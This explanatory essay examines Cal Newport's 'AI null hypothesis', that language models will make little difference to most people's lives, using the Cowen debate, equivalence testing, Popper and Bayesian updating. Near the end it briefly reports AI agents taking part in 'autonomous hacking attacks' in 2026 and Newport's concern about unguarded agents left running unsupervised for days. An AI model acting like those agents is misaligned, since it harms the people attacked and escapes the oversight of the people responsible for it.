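# The AI null hypothesis: could large language models turn out to matter little, and how would we know?

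## What the AI null hypothesis claims

The AI null hypothesis is the claim that large language models will make no notable difference to most people's lives within five to seven years. Cal Newport, a Georgetown computer scientist and author, named it in May 2023 in *The Productive Life*, episode 247 of his podcast *Deep Questions*. He said that nobody had yet refuted the claim and that only changes people could observe in the world would do so. He put its probability between 10 and 50 percent.

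A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next fragment of text. It can write an essay, answer a question or produce computer code by predicting one fragment after another. In November 2022, the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use such a model through a chat window. Developers have since trained models to carry out long tasks with other software.

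### The argument with Tyler Cowen

Newport was responding to Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) wrote mainly against the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. He published the piece on his blog in March, and the online magazine The Free Press reprinted it on 4 May as "There is no turning back on AI". He argued that most living Americans have known only physical safety and no radical technological change, and that AI was about to bring such change. He compared AI to Gutenberg's printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions and perhaps the Wars of Religion, none of which anyone at the time foresaw. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely, because arguing at length about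 a future creates the illusion that one can predict it.

Newport accepted nearly all of this in the segment, which his channel later released as a separate video titled *The AI Revolution*. He drew practical advice from it, the Impacts rule: update on changes that have happened, and ignore predictions and thought experiments. Two years later, in *No One Knows Anything About AI*, he gave readers much the same advice, telling them to look for tangible changes in areas they cared about.

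Newport did not accept Cowen's premise that a disruption on Gutenberg's scale was certain. He was undecided about whether it would happen. Cowen's certainty is a real weakness in his argument, because if nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, it is odd to be sure in 2023 that this one belongs with the printing press. Cowen could answer that we can know a major disruption is coming without knowing its specific effects, but his essay offers little argument for how large it will be. Newport also argued from a base rate. People remember Gutenberg and forget the many inventions that thrilled their contemporaries and left the world roughly as it was, and he thought the forgotten inventions outnumber the others. He gave no count, and any count would depend on which inventions qualify as thrilling.

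### The wording

Newport's AI null hypothesis is that the "ultra large language model revolution" that began with GPT-3 "is not actually going to make a notable impact on most people's lives" over "the next five or seven years". These quotations come from an automatic transcript. Nearly every term in the hypothesis needs a more precise definition before anyone can check it.

Newport's hypothesis is about GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and its successors, not AI in general. In one of his scenarios for the hypothesis coming true, customers drop the big language models for "a bespoke AI model", so even a great success for some specialised system of another kind would not refute his claim. Agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, are a less clear case. It seems fair to count what they do, since the language model makes their decisions.

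The window starts with the episode, which the podcast directory PodM8 dates to 8 May 2023, so it closes between May 2028 and May 2030. The separate video is later; Summify's *Deep Questions with Cal Newport* lists it under 23 August. By December 2026, about 43 months had passed, roughly 70 percent of the shorter window and half of the longer one.

The word "notable" makes the hypothesis imprecise. Newport came closest to explaining it when he spoke of a "material impact" on people's day-to-day experience, but "material" is no more precise. Informed people can also differ widely on how large an impact to expect. According to *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* (DeLong, 2025), the technology analyst Ben Thompson treats an impact like that of the microprocessor as the low case. The economic historian Brad DeLong thought this crazy and had seen nothing to make him rate language models above the spreadsheet.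 Even people who agreed with DeLong on every fact could disagree about whether the null hypothesis had held, because the spreadsheet changed accounting and finance a great deal, yet plenty of people have never opened one.

The phrase "most people's lives" makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Taken literally, "most" means a majority, so the hypothesis could hold even if language models transformed an entire profession. Newport did not say whose majority he meant, though his examples are nearly all American, or whether using the technology is enough to count. Bari Weiss, introducing Cowen in The Free Press, wrote that 100 million people used ChatGPT every day, but a person can use a tool daily and live much as before. *Who Asked For This?* describes ordinary people as encountering AI mainly as a wordier kind of Google. Language models may also affect people who have never used a chatbot,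 who could lose a job to one or pay less for something because of one.

In 2023, Newport put the probability of the hypothesis between 10 and 50 percent. The odds at the two ends of that range, 1 to 9 and even, differ by a factor of nine. He said the hypothesis was not necessarily "the likely outcome", and he gave Cowen at least a 50 percent chance of being right. It is therefore wrong to quote him as predicting that language models would matter little, since a notable impact is at least as likely as not throughout his range.

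### His reasons, and the signs he named

Some of Newport's reasons were technical. The models of spring 2023 made things up, and he suspected that this would become a bigger problem once companies tried to adapt them to particular jobs. He also thought that the models had no concepts behind the words, because they had learned only to produce grammatical text that matched the content and style of a request. He knew OpenAI's reply, that a program has to pick up something like understanding in order to predict text well, but it didn't persuade him. He should have given it some weight, because knowing what a training procedure rewards doesn't tell us the limits of what the resulting system can do. He was also describing the models of 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then.

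Newport also argued that running such large models might cost more than the results were worth. Another of his reasons was that people posted their most striking exchanges with chatbots but not the failures, which his acquaintances kept sending him. Readers of the striking exchanges imagine the kind of mind that could have written them, perhaps a thirteen-year-old's, then imagine what else such a mind could do, and worry about those imagined abilities. That seems a fair description of much of the commentary from 2023.

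However, "limits will emerge" and "the costs will prove too high" are both predictions, so by the Impacts rule they deserve no more attention than "this industry will vanish". Newport can use them to explain where his 10 to 50 percent came from, but by his own standard they don't count as evidence for the hypothesis.

Newport told listeners to watch for concrete signs: a company that fires 30 percent of its staff, a company that closes, a job that no longer exists, a publisher that dismisses all its authors. His co-host brought up Chegg, an online homework-help business whose chief executive had blamed ChatGPT for falling sales. Newport agreed that this was the right kind of sign but said that it did not worry him by itself.

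Newport also described what might happen if the hypothesis held. OpenAI's revenue would climb and then dwindle as customers found that they could already do the work themselves or hire someone to do it. (An investor in the company had told him that it was on track for more than $100 million and might be heading for a billion dollars a year.) The number of people using the chatbot would peak at the 100 million then trying it out. Programmers would get something like autocomplete, the code editor feature that lists the available commands as one types. He rated that feature among the biggest productivity gains in coding in twenty years, though nobody had asked whether it would end programming.

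The autocomplete example shows his threshold more clearly than anything else in the segment. He evidently doesn't consider a large productivity gain in one trade notable. But if his wording is taken literally, his signs on the other side also fall short. A firm that cuts a third of its staff has changed those employees' lives, but most people have never heard of it. Getting from such cases to "most people" requires adding them up or measuring a whole population, which makes the question statistical.

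### What a null hypothesis is

In statistics, a null hypothesis is usually the assumption that some effect is exactly zero, for example that a drug makes no difference to the average patient. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains how to test such a hypothesis. The analyst assumes that the null and everything else in the statistical model are true, then calculates how often data would fall at least as far from the model's prediction as the actual data did. This frequency is the P value. If it is low, by custom below 0.05, the analyst rejects the null.

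A high P value does not show that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is. The same data may fit many other hypotheses as well or better, and in a small study even a large effect may not be statistically significant. Yet Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites an estimate that about half of research papers falsely report a non-significant result as no effect.

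A confidence interval is more informative because it shows the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject. If the model's assumptions hold, an average of 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals an analyst computes over many repetitions will contain the true effect. When an interval is narrow and around zero, the data reject large effects, but an interval that runs from a large loss to a large gain also includes zero and provides almost no information about the effect.

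No data set can show that an effect is exactly zero, so anyone who wants to claim "no effect" has to name the smallest effect that would matter, Δ. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this the "smallest effect size of interest". *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends that psychologists then try to reject two null hypotheses: that the true effect is Δ or more, and that it is −Δ or less. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the effect lies between −Δ and Δ, and so is negligible by the chosen standard. With each test at the 5 percent level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval fits entirely between −Δ and Δ.

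Halsey gives an invented example in which a researcher tests whether a red deer stag's heart rate differs between walking and rutting. Differences under 10 beats a minute do not matter, because that is the margin of error when converting heart rate to energy use. An ordinary test gives P = 0.245, which many researchers would report as "no difference". In one version of the data, the two one-sided tests give P values of 0.003 and 0.01, so the researcher can conclude that any difference is under 10 beats a minute. In another version, they give 0.003 and 0.437, so a meaningful difference in one direction is still possible and the researcher needs data from more deer.

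The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest change in hourly pay that matters is 2 percent.

| 90 percent interval for the effect on pay | Includes zero? | Within ±2 percent? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to +1.0 percent | yes | yes | a precise null |
| −5 to +6 percent | yes | no | inconclusive |
| +0.3 to +0.9 percent | no | yes | a real effect, too small to matter |
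| +3 to +7 percent | no | no | an effect that matters |

A precise null, in the top row, is an estimate near zero whose interval is narrow enough to rule out effects above a stated size. Newspaper reports of studies that "found no effect" of AI rarely distinguish it from the row below, and economists sometimes miss the distinction too. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald reanalysed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 recent articles from top journals. For the average claim, between 36 and 63 percent of the supporting estimates failed even a lenient test of whether they ruled out effects above a stated size.

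Economists have the advantage of large data sets. *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics* argues that failure to reject a null can be highly informative when samples are large and few people believed beforehand that the effect was exactly zero. This does not really contradict the warnings from biology and psychology. A study of millions of workers would probably have detected any sizeable effect, so its failure to find one is evidence against such an effect.

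Researchers have to fix the margin, Δ, before they see the results. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that the test can hardly ever succeed if the margin is too small, that success is meaningless if it is too large, and that nobody knows quite how a margin chosen afterwards will bias the result. Newport said "notable" where he should have specified Δ, though he can hardly be blamed for that in a podcast segment.

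Newport's choice of null hypothesis also matters. When the evidence is too thin to reject any hypothesis, the one chosen as the null seems right by default. Newport chose "no notable impact", but one could as easily choose "an impact like that of the internet" and demand evidence against that. Support for Newport's claim has to come from studies that could have detected a notable impact and ruled one out, not just from a lack of evidence against the claim.

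### Popper and the closing date

Newport cited the philosopher of science Karl Popper on how the hypothesis might be disproved. Popper held that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. A scientific theory must therefore rule something out, and scientists test it by looking for what it rules out.

The AI null hypothesis is that large language models will have no notable impact before the window closes. It could be refuted for good on any day from May 2023 onward, but it can't be confirmed until 2028 at the earliest, or 2030 for anyone who holds Newport to the longer period. Until then, a defender can say only that it has not yet been refuted, which was already true the day after the episode and would still be true now if the impact were going to arrive in 2029. Unlike the claim about swans, the hypothesis has an end date, so it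 can eventually be confirmed.

However, no single observation can refute the hypothesis the way one black swan refutes "all swans are white", because the claim is about most people. Without a threshold for what counts as notable, the hypothesis may rule out nothing. A determined defender could dismiss any effect as not notable, and a determined opponent could have declared the hypothesis refuted in the spring of 2023 by pointing to Chegg. The hypothesis therefore needs a smallest effect that matters, both for statistical reasons and to meet Popper's requirement that it be falsifiable.

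Newport's own habits of speech are less strict than Popper's. He talks of "data points" and attaches a probability to the hypothesis, which Popper disliked doing with theories and which a P value cannot supply. The tool for that is Bayes' rule. In the form that Halsey gives:

prior odds × Bayes factor = posterior odds

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. By the convention Halsey reports, a factor of 3 is moderate evidence and a factor of 10 is strong. Newport's range puts the odds for the null between 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Strong evidence against the null (a factor of 10) would lower its probability to between 1 and 9 percent, and equally strong evidence for it would raise its probability to between 53 and 91 percent. Readers who started at opposite ends of the range would still disagree after either result, but by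 less if the evidence went against the null.

This also explains why Newport was right to give little weight to the news about Chegg. Chatbots that answer homework questions could ruin a homework company whether or not they changed anything else, so the Bayes factor for the news is close to 1.

### Neighbouring claims

People most often confuse Newport's claim with the claim of a capability plateau, meaning that the models stop improving or improve much more slowly. Newport has encouraged the confusion by making both claims. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered* quotes him telling NPR, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, that it "was not a transformative piece of technology", which is a judgement about a product. Neither claim implies the other. Models could stop improving tomorrow and still change most people's lives as firms and households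 learned to use them, or they could improve for years while hospitals, schools and offices changed little. How good or bad a new model is therefore doesn't settle whether the null hypothesis is true.

Whether AI shares are overpriced depends on how the companies' profits compare with what investors paid for the shares. Railway shares crashed in Britain in the late 1840s, but the railways still transformed the country. If competition between model makers drives prices down, most of the benefit could go to users, and shareholders could lose heavily even if the technology changed everyone's life. But if language models make no notable difference by 2030, it is hard to see how the companies that sell them could have been worth what investors paid.

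The view that AI will matter enormously, but slowly, is the hardest to tell apart from the null hypothesis. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, can take decades because it includes the reorganising they have to do before they profit from it. Cowen compares AI to the printing press. Gutenberg finished his Bible around 1455, and seven years later few Europeans had probably seen a printed book. If Newport had proposed a "printing null hypothesis" for the next five or seven years, he would have been right, and Cowen would also have been right that printing would matter enormously. The two men therefore disagree less than they appear to, since the null hypothesis could hold until May 2030 and language models could still turn out to be as important as the press.

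Newport has since moved somewhat toward a middle position. In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he grants that AI is "undeniably starting to impact the knowledge sector", in ways he finds weirder and less dire than the forecasts. Cowen, too, now sounds less like someone who expects upheaval. In May 2026, he told an audience of tech professionals at the New York Public Library that they would find the AI world uncomfortable, but that life for the vast majority of Americans would feel "more normal, maybe happier" (Fortune, 2026). He also argued that if AI lifted economic growth to 2.5 percent, the national debt would settle at a manageable level. Such growth with little change in daily life could count for or against Newport, depending on whether one looks at incomes or asks people how their lives have changed.

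## Should only actual impacts count?

Newport gave his reasons for the Impacts rule in passing, to a podcast audience. Written out as an argument, they run as follows:

1. People are bad at predicting the effects of radical technologies.
2. Much commentary on AI infers a mind from a few selected outputs and then imagines what such a mind would do.
3. Worry about imagined outcomes is wasted.
4. Real impacts will show themselves.
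5. So the public should update on impacts and on nothing else.

Newport never stated the fourth premise, but the argument fails without it, because someone who ignores forecasts and also misses the impacts learns nothing. He made exceptions for people who must predict what will happen to their own company in the next six months and for people whose job is AI.

### How bad are the predictions?

Newport took the first premise from Cowen, who was writing about the medium and long term and thought people could predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly". A window of five to seven years is somewhere between the short and long term. Forecasts for it deserve some attention if it counts as short term. Otherwise, nobody can say much about 2030, so nobody can confidently predict that life then will be much like life in 2023.

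Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives some good examples of failed prediction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it within 121 years. Others were asked when machines could do every task, which sounds like much the same thing, and they gave 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for several individual occupations and may have pushed the last date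 back to stay consistent. Even so, a forecast that shifts by 77 years with the questionnaire is unreliable.

So the premise looks right about timing. But Wright and Fermi both expected less than what happened, and expected it later, so their mistakes are no reason to discount bold forecasts more heavily than "nothing much by 2030". Nor do they prove that forecasters are generally too cautious. Other forecasts have been far too early, and AI has gone through several "winters" after overexcited predictions.

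The premise is weaker for near-term technical questions. A reader commenting on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* objected that Cowen was using the difficulty of foreseeing long-run effects to dispute technical arguments about immediate ones. An engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to the world. In For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner objected that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it were the ones now worried about controlling AI. That is a fair point against distrusting all forecasters. But the null hypothesis is about what happens to most people's lives. Those forecasters predicted what the models would be able to do, and their success is only weak evidence that they can predict the effect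 on people's lives.

### Radical agnosticism and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen's radical agnosticism goes further than distrust of particular forecasters, since he would not argue with believers in an AI catastrophe on their own terms. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that Cowen had gone from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Alexander considered three versions of the argument, looking for one that would work.

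People can usually find a class of past events that gives the base rate they want. Alexander asked which base rate would apply to a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. For AI, one could argue that inventions hardly ever kill humanity, so the risk starts very low and vague arguments can't raise it. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0 percent. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species of human ancestor has wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Newport's argument from forgotten inventions has the same problem.

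Even if catastrophe is one possibility among a hundred, its chance isn't necessarily about 1 percent, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, or the ship might be empty, but thinking up another hundred harmless stories does not make the ship any safer.

Another possible version, the closest to the AI null hypothesis, treats a claim as false until someone proves it. Alexander recalled that when the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, doctors found no study of whether it spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. They had no evidence that it didn't, either, but they felt they needed none because they had made "no spread" the null hypothesis.

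Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is less secure. He would give a probability of 50 percent to a statement he knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But if a bloxor must be exactly one of greeblic, grooblic or grublic, the three statements can't all have a probability of 50 percent. Alexander has a better case when he asks Cowen for a number. A "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 33 percent, Alexander's own estimate for human extinction from AI, and those call for very different policies.

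Cowen answered in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that this was a "gross misrepresentation". His critical point had been that AI was coming anyway. He also accused Alexander of ignoring competition from China and Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put odds on the outcomes. He thought engineers couldn't make AI much safer until they had seen more of AI's progress.

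Cowen's essay partly supports him. In it, he compares two uncertain futures and denies that anyone can choose a third in which nothing changes. He never claimed that ignorance makes AI safe. But he did write that the good would "considerably outweigh the bad", and someone who can't put odds on the outcomes can't justify "considerably". According to Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI 6 Agents of Change*, Alexander replied again in a comment, arguing that whether anyone can stop AI is a separate question from whether stopping it would be wise. If China won't stop burning coal, that is a serious problem for climate policy, but not a reason to give up on it.

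In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution whether anyone had published a refereed paper with a formal model showing a high risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in every area. He had found none, and asked young readers what they would infer from that. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, knew of one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. He did not think a formal model would help much, because most people who found the danger credible would want to investigate it whether they put its probability at 10 percent or 90 percent.

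Cowen's request suggests that, unlike Newport, he could be persuaded by a good enough model before anything had happened. Under the Impacts rule, no model should change anyone's mind before then.

Newport gives a notable impact at least an even chance, so he avoids Alexander's fallacy in his beliefs. But a listener who follows his rule will do nothing until an impact occurs, just as someone sure of the null hypothesis would.

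### Imagined minds and wasted worry

Newport's second premise is fair, but it applies only to arguments that start from an imagined mind. It does not apply to an economist who measures how much faster people finish a task with a language model and multiplies by the number of people who do that task.

People also imagine limits on what AI can do. Yudkowsky once attended a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent,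 and within months a paper reported a result of up to 70. That didn't refute the prediction, but experts who spoke confidently about the coming decades had struggled to say what AI wouldn't do in the next two years.

For the third premise, Newport drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists treat "predicting the future" as a distorted habit of thought. Most of the predicted events never happen, so getting upset about them is pointless. This is sensible advice about mood, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a forecast is true or decide whether to prepare for it.

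Most predictions fail, but that isn't a sufficient reason to ignore them. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi retells Alexander's story of a security guard at a pillow shop in Topeka who has learned that every noise is the wind. If burglars come once every decade or two, he could say "wind" for his entire career and never be wrong, but the owner might as well not employ him.

People can also prepare without fretting. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Cowen, despite his agnosticism, has funded research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

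Newport told his listeners it was best not to fight the impacts because there was "nothing you can do about them". If that were true, early warning would have no value and waiting would do no harm. But people can save money, learn another trade or vote, and most of those work better with some notice.

### Would anyone notice?

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three didn't react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people don't want to look panicky, so each stays calm and glances at the others, who are doing the same. He argues that someone who sees smoke under a door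 has a better reason to believe there is a fire than someone who only hears an alarm. When an alarm rings, though, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky predicted that there would be signs of AGI before it arrived, but none that people would generally accept as a warning. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, one could conclude that machines were getting closer to general intelligence or that chess required less of it than people had thought. Yudkowsky thinks the win mostly showed the latter. He expected people to keep explaining away such signs until AGI arrived.

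People can explain away Newport's signs too, since a firm that dismisses 30 percent of its staff and blames AI may have had other reasons. But Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of AGI, which he thought might come with little public warning. Wages and working hours, by contrast, change gradually, and statisticians can measure them without waiting for other people to react. Yudkowsky's claim is also hard to test, because any disagreement about a sign seems to confirm it.

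Jacob Coxon's public resignation letter in September 2026 came fairly close to an alarm. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the letter accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), it drew more than 100 million views within days and got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. The letter added little evidence about AI, since Geoffrey Hinton and others had given similar warnings before. But it was so widely read that each reader could assume everyone else in the debate had seen it too. They still did not agree about it. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

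Impacts may also come late. *AI risks* (Further or Alternatively, March 2023), a blog post, described a graph of the trouble AI causes against its cleverness. AI had already passed the seagull, the angry dog and the hippo in cleverness, and the line was still flat. The post acknowledged that straight lines don't go on forever but found no evidence that this one would rise. It has risen since. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took part in what Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called "autonomous hacking attacks". Nobody could have predicted those attacks from the flat part of the graph alone.

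When a problem grows exponentially, even a short delay in responding can do a lot of harm. Suppose that infections in an epidemic double every three days and that a lockdown takes two weeks to work. When 1 percent of a city's people have caught the disease, it has still made no notable difference to most people's lives. But if the city waits until then to lock down, about 25 percent will have caught it before the lockdown has any effect.

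Growth rates are observable, so Newport could add them to his rule without admitting thought experiments. They would be of limited help with AI, because nobody can tell from the start of a curve where it will level off.

Some effects can't be undone. If AI killed everyone, the null hypothesis would be false, but nobody would be left to find out. In a milder case, if employers in a trade stop taking apprentices because they expect AI to do the apprentices' work, the trade will be short of experienced people ten years later, even if the employers have changed their minds by then.

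### Who can afford to wait

Whether to wait depends on what waiting costs. Let p be the probability of the harmful impact, L the extra loss from preparing too late, and C the cost of preparing now. Preparing now is worthwhile, on average, when

p × L > C

Most people can wait to see how much language models matter. They can learn to use a chatbot in a few days, so starting a year late loses them little, and the tools may be easier to use by then. Waiting is harder for people who are choosing a four-year degree or taking out a mortgage they can afford only on their present salary.

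A firm may have more to lose. If preparing would cost it $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost it $20 million, it should prepare when the probability of the impact is above 5 percent. Newport's range implies a probability of 50 to 90 percent for some notable impact, though not every notable impact would hurt this firm. His exception for people who have to look six months ahead is also too narrow for business, since a firm that signs a ten-year lease on a call centre is implicitly forecasting its needs for ten years.

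Regulators probably have the weakest case for waiting, because laws take years to pass and the public relies on regulators to prevent harm, not just record it. But a law based on a bad forecast can also do damage, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws. The best early measures are therefore cheap and easy to reverse, such as requiring firms to report incidents or paying statistical offices to ask about AI use. These measures would also make Newport's fourth premise more accurate, since people can detect impacts much sooner when somebody is collecting the data.

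### What three quiet years would tell us

Bayes' rule shows how much someone should learn from seeing nothing. Start with a probability of 30 percent for the null hypothesis, the middle of Newport's range. Suppose that if the null is true, the chance of seeing no clear impact in the first three years is 95 percent. The other 5 percent allows for false alarms. Suppose also that if a large effect is coming late in the window, the chance of seeing no clear impact by then is 70 percent. Both likelihoods are illustrative and don't come from any data. After three quiet years, the probability of the null is

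(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 37 percent

Three years without a clear impact have raised the probability by only seven points. The result depends heavily on the 70 percent figure, which the table varies while holding everything else fixed.

| Chance of three quiet years if a large effect is coming | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null afterwards |
|---|---|---|
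| 95 percent | 1.0 | 30 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.1 | 31 percent |
| 70 percent | 1.4 | 37 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.9 | 45 percent |
| 30 percent | 3.2 | 58 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.5 | 80 percent |

Three quiet years should barely change the view of someone who thinks that large effects always start slowly, but they should bring someone who expected upheaval by 2026 close to accepting the null hypothesis. These two people can agree on every observation and still end up 49 points apart.

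A clear impact would be much more informative. With the original numbers, the chance of seeing one is 5 percent if the null is true and 30 percent if a large effect is coming, so seeing one would cut the probability of the null from 30 percent to about 7 percent. This supports Newport's advice to pay attention when something does happen, but not treating a lack of news as equally strong evidence for the null.

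How much the quiet years count against a large effect also depends on when that effect was predicted to arrive. Suppose that half of the remaining 70 percent belongs to an early effect, with a 10 percent chance of three quiet years, and half to an effect that comes later but before the window closes, with a 90 percent chance. After three quiet years, the null rises from 30 to 45 percent, the early effect falls from 35 to about 5.5, and the late effect rises from 35 to just under 50. The quiet years are evidence against the people who predicted a large effect soon, but they support those who predicted one later as well as Newport.

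All of this assumes three quiet years. Whether the years since May 2023 have been quiet is a question for the data.

### Does Newport follow his own rule?

The 70 percent in the example is a prediction, and so is any alternative figure. Choosing one requires an estimate of how quickly a large effect would become visible, based on history, a model of how firms adopt technology or, if neither is available, a thought experiment. Nobody can therefore update on impacts alone, because whether an observation is evidence depends on what people would expect to see under each hypothesis.

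Newport based his own figure of 10 to 50 percent partly on predictions too, so if the Impacts rule is about what counts as evidence, he broke it in the same segment where he announced it. He can defend it more easily as a rule about attention. Most people gain little from following every forecast about AI, and a computer scientist can follow them for them. This reading also fits his exception for people whose job is AI.

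But Newport's post of 9 September 2026 is hard to reconcile with even the milder version. He was responding to statements Anthropic employees had made after Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, had put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In 2023 Newport had advised listeners to hear claims about what AI could do as the "wah, wah" of the adults in Charlie Brown cartoons. This time he called the statements stunning and told his readers they should be angry.

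Part of his reaction is consistent with the rule. The hacking attacks had happened, and it is a fact that a company's senior staff believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Newport did not accept their forecast, because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He also cited evidence about actual incidents. OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

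In the rest of the post, Newport argued from how the systems work. He described an agent as an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step toward a goal, carries out the answer, records what happened and prompts the model again. He considered most agents harmless, but worried about those with hacking tools, a model without its guardrails and few or no limits on the commands they will execute, which their developers leave running for days without supervision. He concluded that unrestricted models with powerful tools "will inevitably create issues". He wanted the companies to stop making such agents more powerful, and called a proposed boycott of their consumer products "a good start".

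That is a prediction, more confident than any he made in 2023, and a call to act before the worst of the harm occurs. It is also reasonable, like the engineer's warning about the reactor, because it concerns the near future and names a cause that somebody could remove. The Impacts rule works better for broad claims about what AI will do to society, where forecasters have little evidence and most people lose little by waiting. The AI null hypothesis is such a claim, and Newport's warning does not count against it, because rogue agents could badly damage some companies and still leave most people's lives much as they were.

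## GPT-5 and the 2025 agents: two announcements of a plateau

In 2025 Newport wrote two articles for The New Yorker about a possible plateau in AI capabilities. In August he asked whether the models had more or less stopped improving, and in December he explained why AI agents had not taken up office work that year. A plateau would make the AI null hypothesis more likely, though it would not prove it, because models no better than those of 2025 would have to change most people's lives.

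### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025), the company called it "much smarter across the board" and more accurate than any earlier reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before answering). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic. A commentator in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* objected that it still could not tell whether any of its output was accurate.

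Newport collected reactions to GPT-5 in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post with the same title as his August article. The model was slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. An early reviewer found it "hard to complain about", which Newport thought was faint praise for a supposedly historic product. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had predicted the disappointment for years, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back the previous model, GPT-4o.

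The petition is poor evidence about capability, since people can prefer a less able model because they like its manner. Opinions also depended on which version people had tried. A reader with a doctorate in a very narrow field told Newport that ChatGPT was terrible at nearly everything the doctorate had involved. When another reader recommended GPT-5's slower "Thinking" mode, the first reader tried it on a puzzle from work, got a confident wrong answer with invented references, and remained unconvinced.

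### Why Newport thought progress had slowed

Newport's explanation starts with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of it. Developers measure how badly a model predicts by a number called the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, a "scaling law", as developers add training text, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). For computing power C, the law was roughly

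loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent cut requires ten times as much again. So the law itself implies diminishing returns. Developers accepted this at first because modest falls in the loss had brought large gains in what people could do with the models. Newport credits larger models and more text for the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4.

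In Newport's account, the companies kept scaling up after GPT-4, but some time later the gains in capability began to shrink. From about the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are graded, and the developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his comparison, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but then the industry stopped building more powerful cars and tuned the ones it had.

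He concluded that post-training could produce better products but not the large leaps that the executives' predictions required. He forecast gradual advances, with a few fields transformed. (He also quoted sceptics who expected the market for AI to stay small.)

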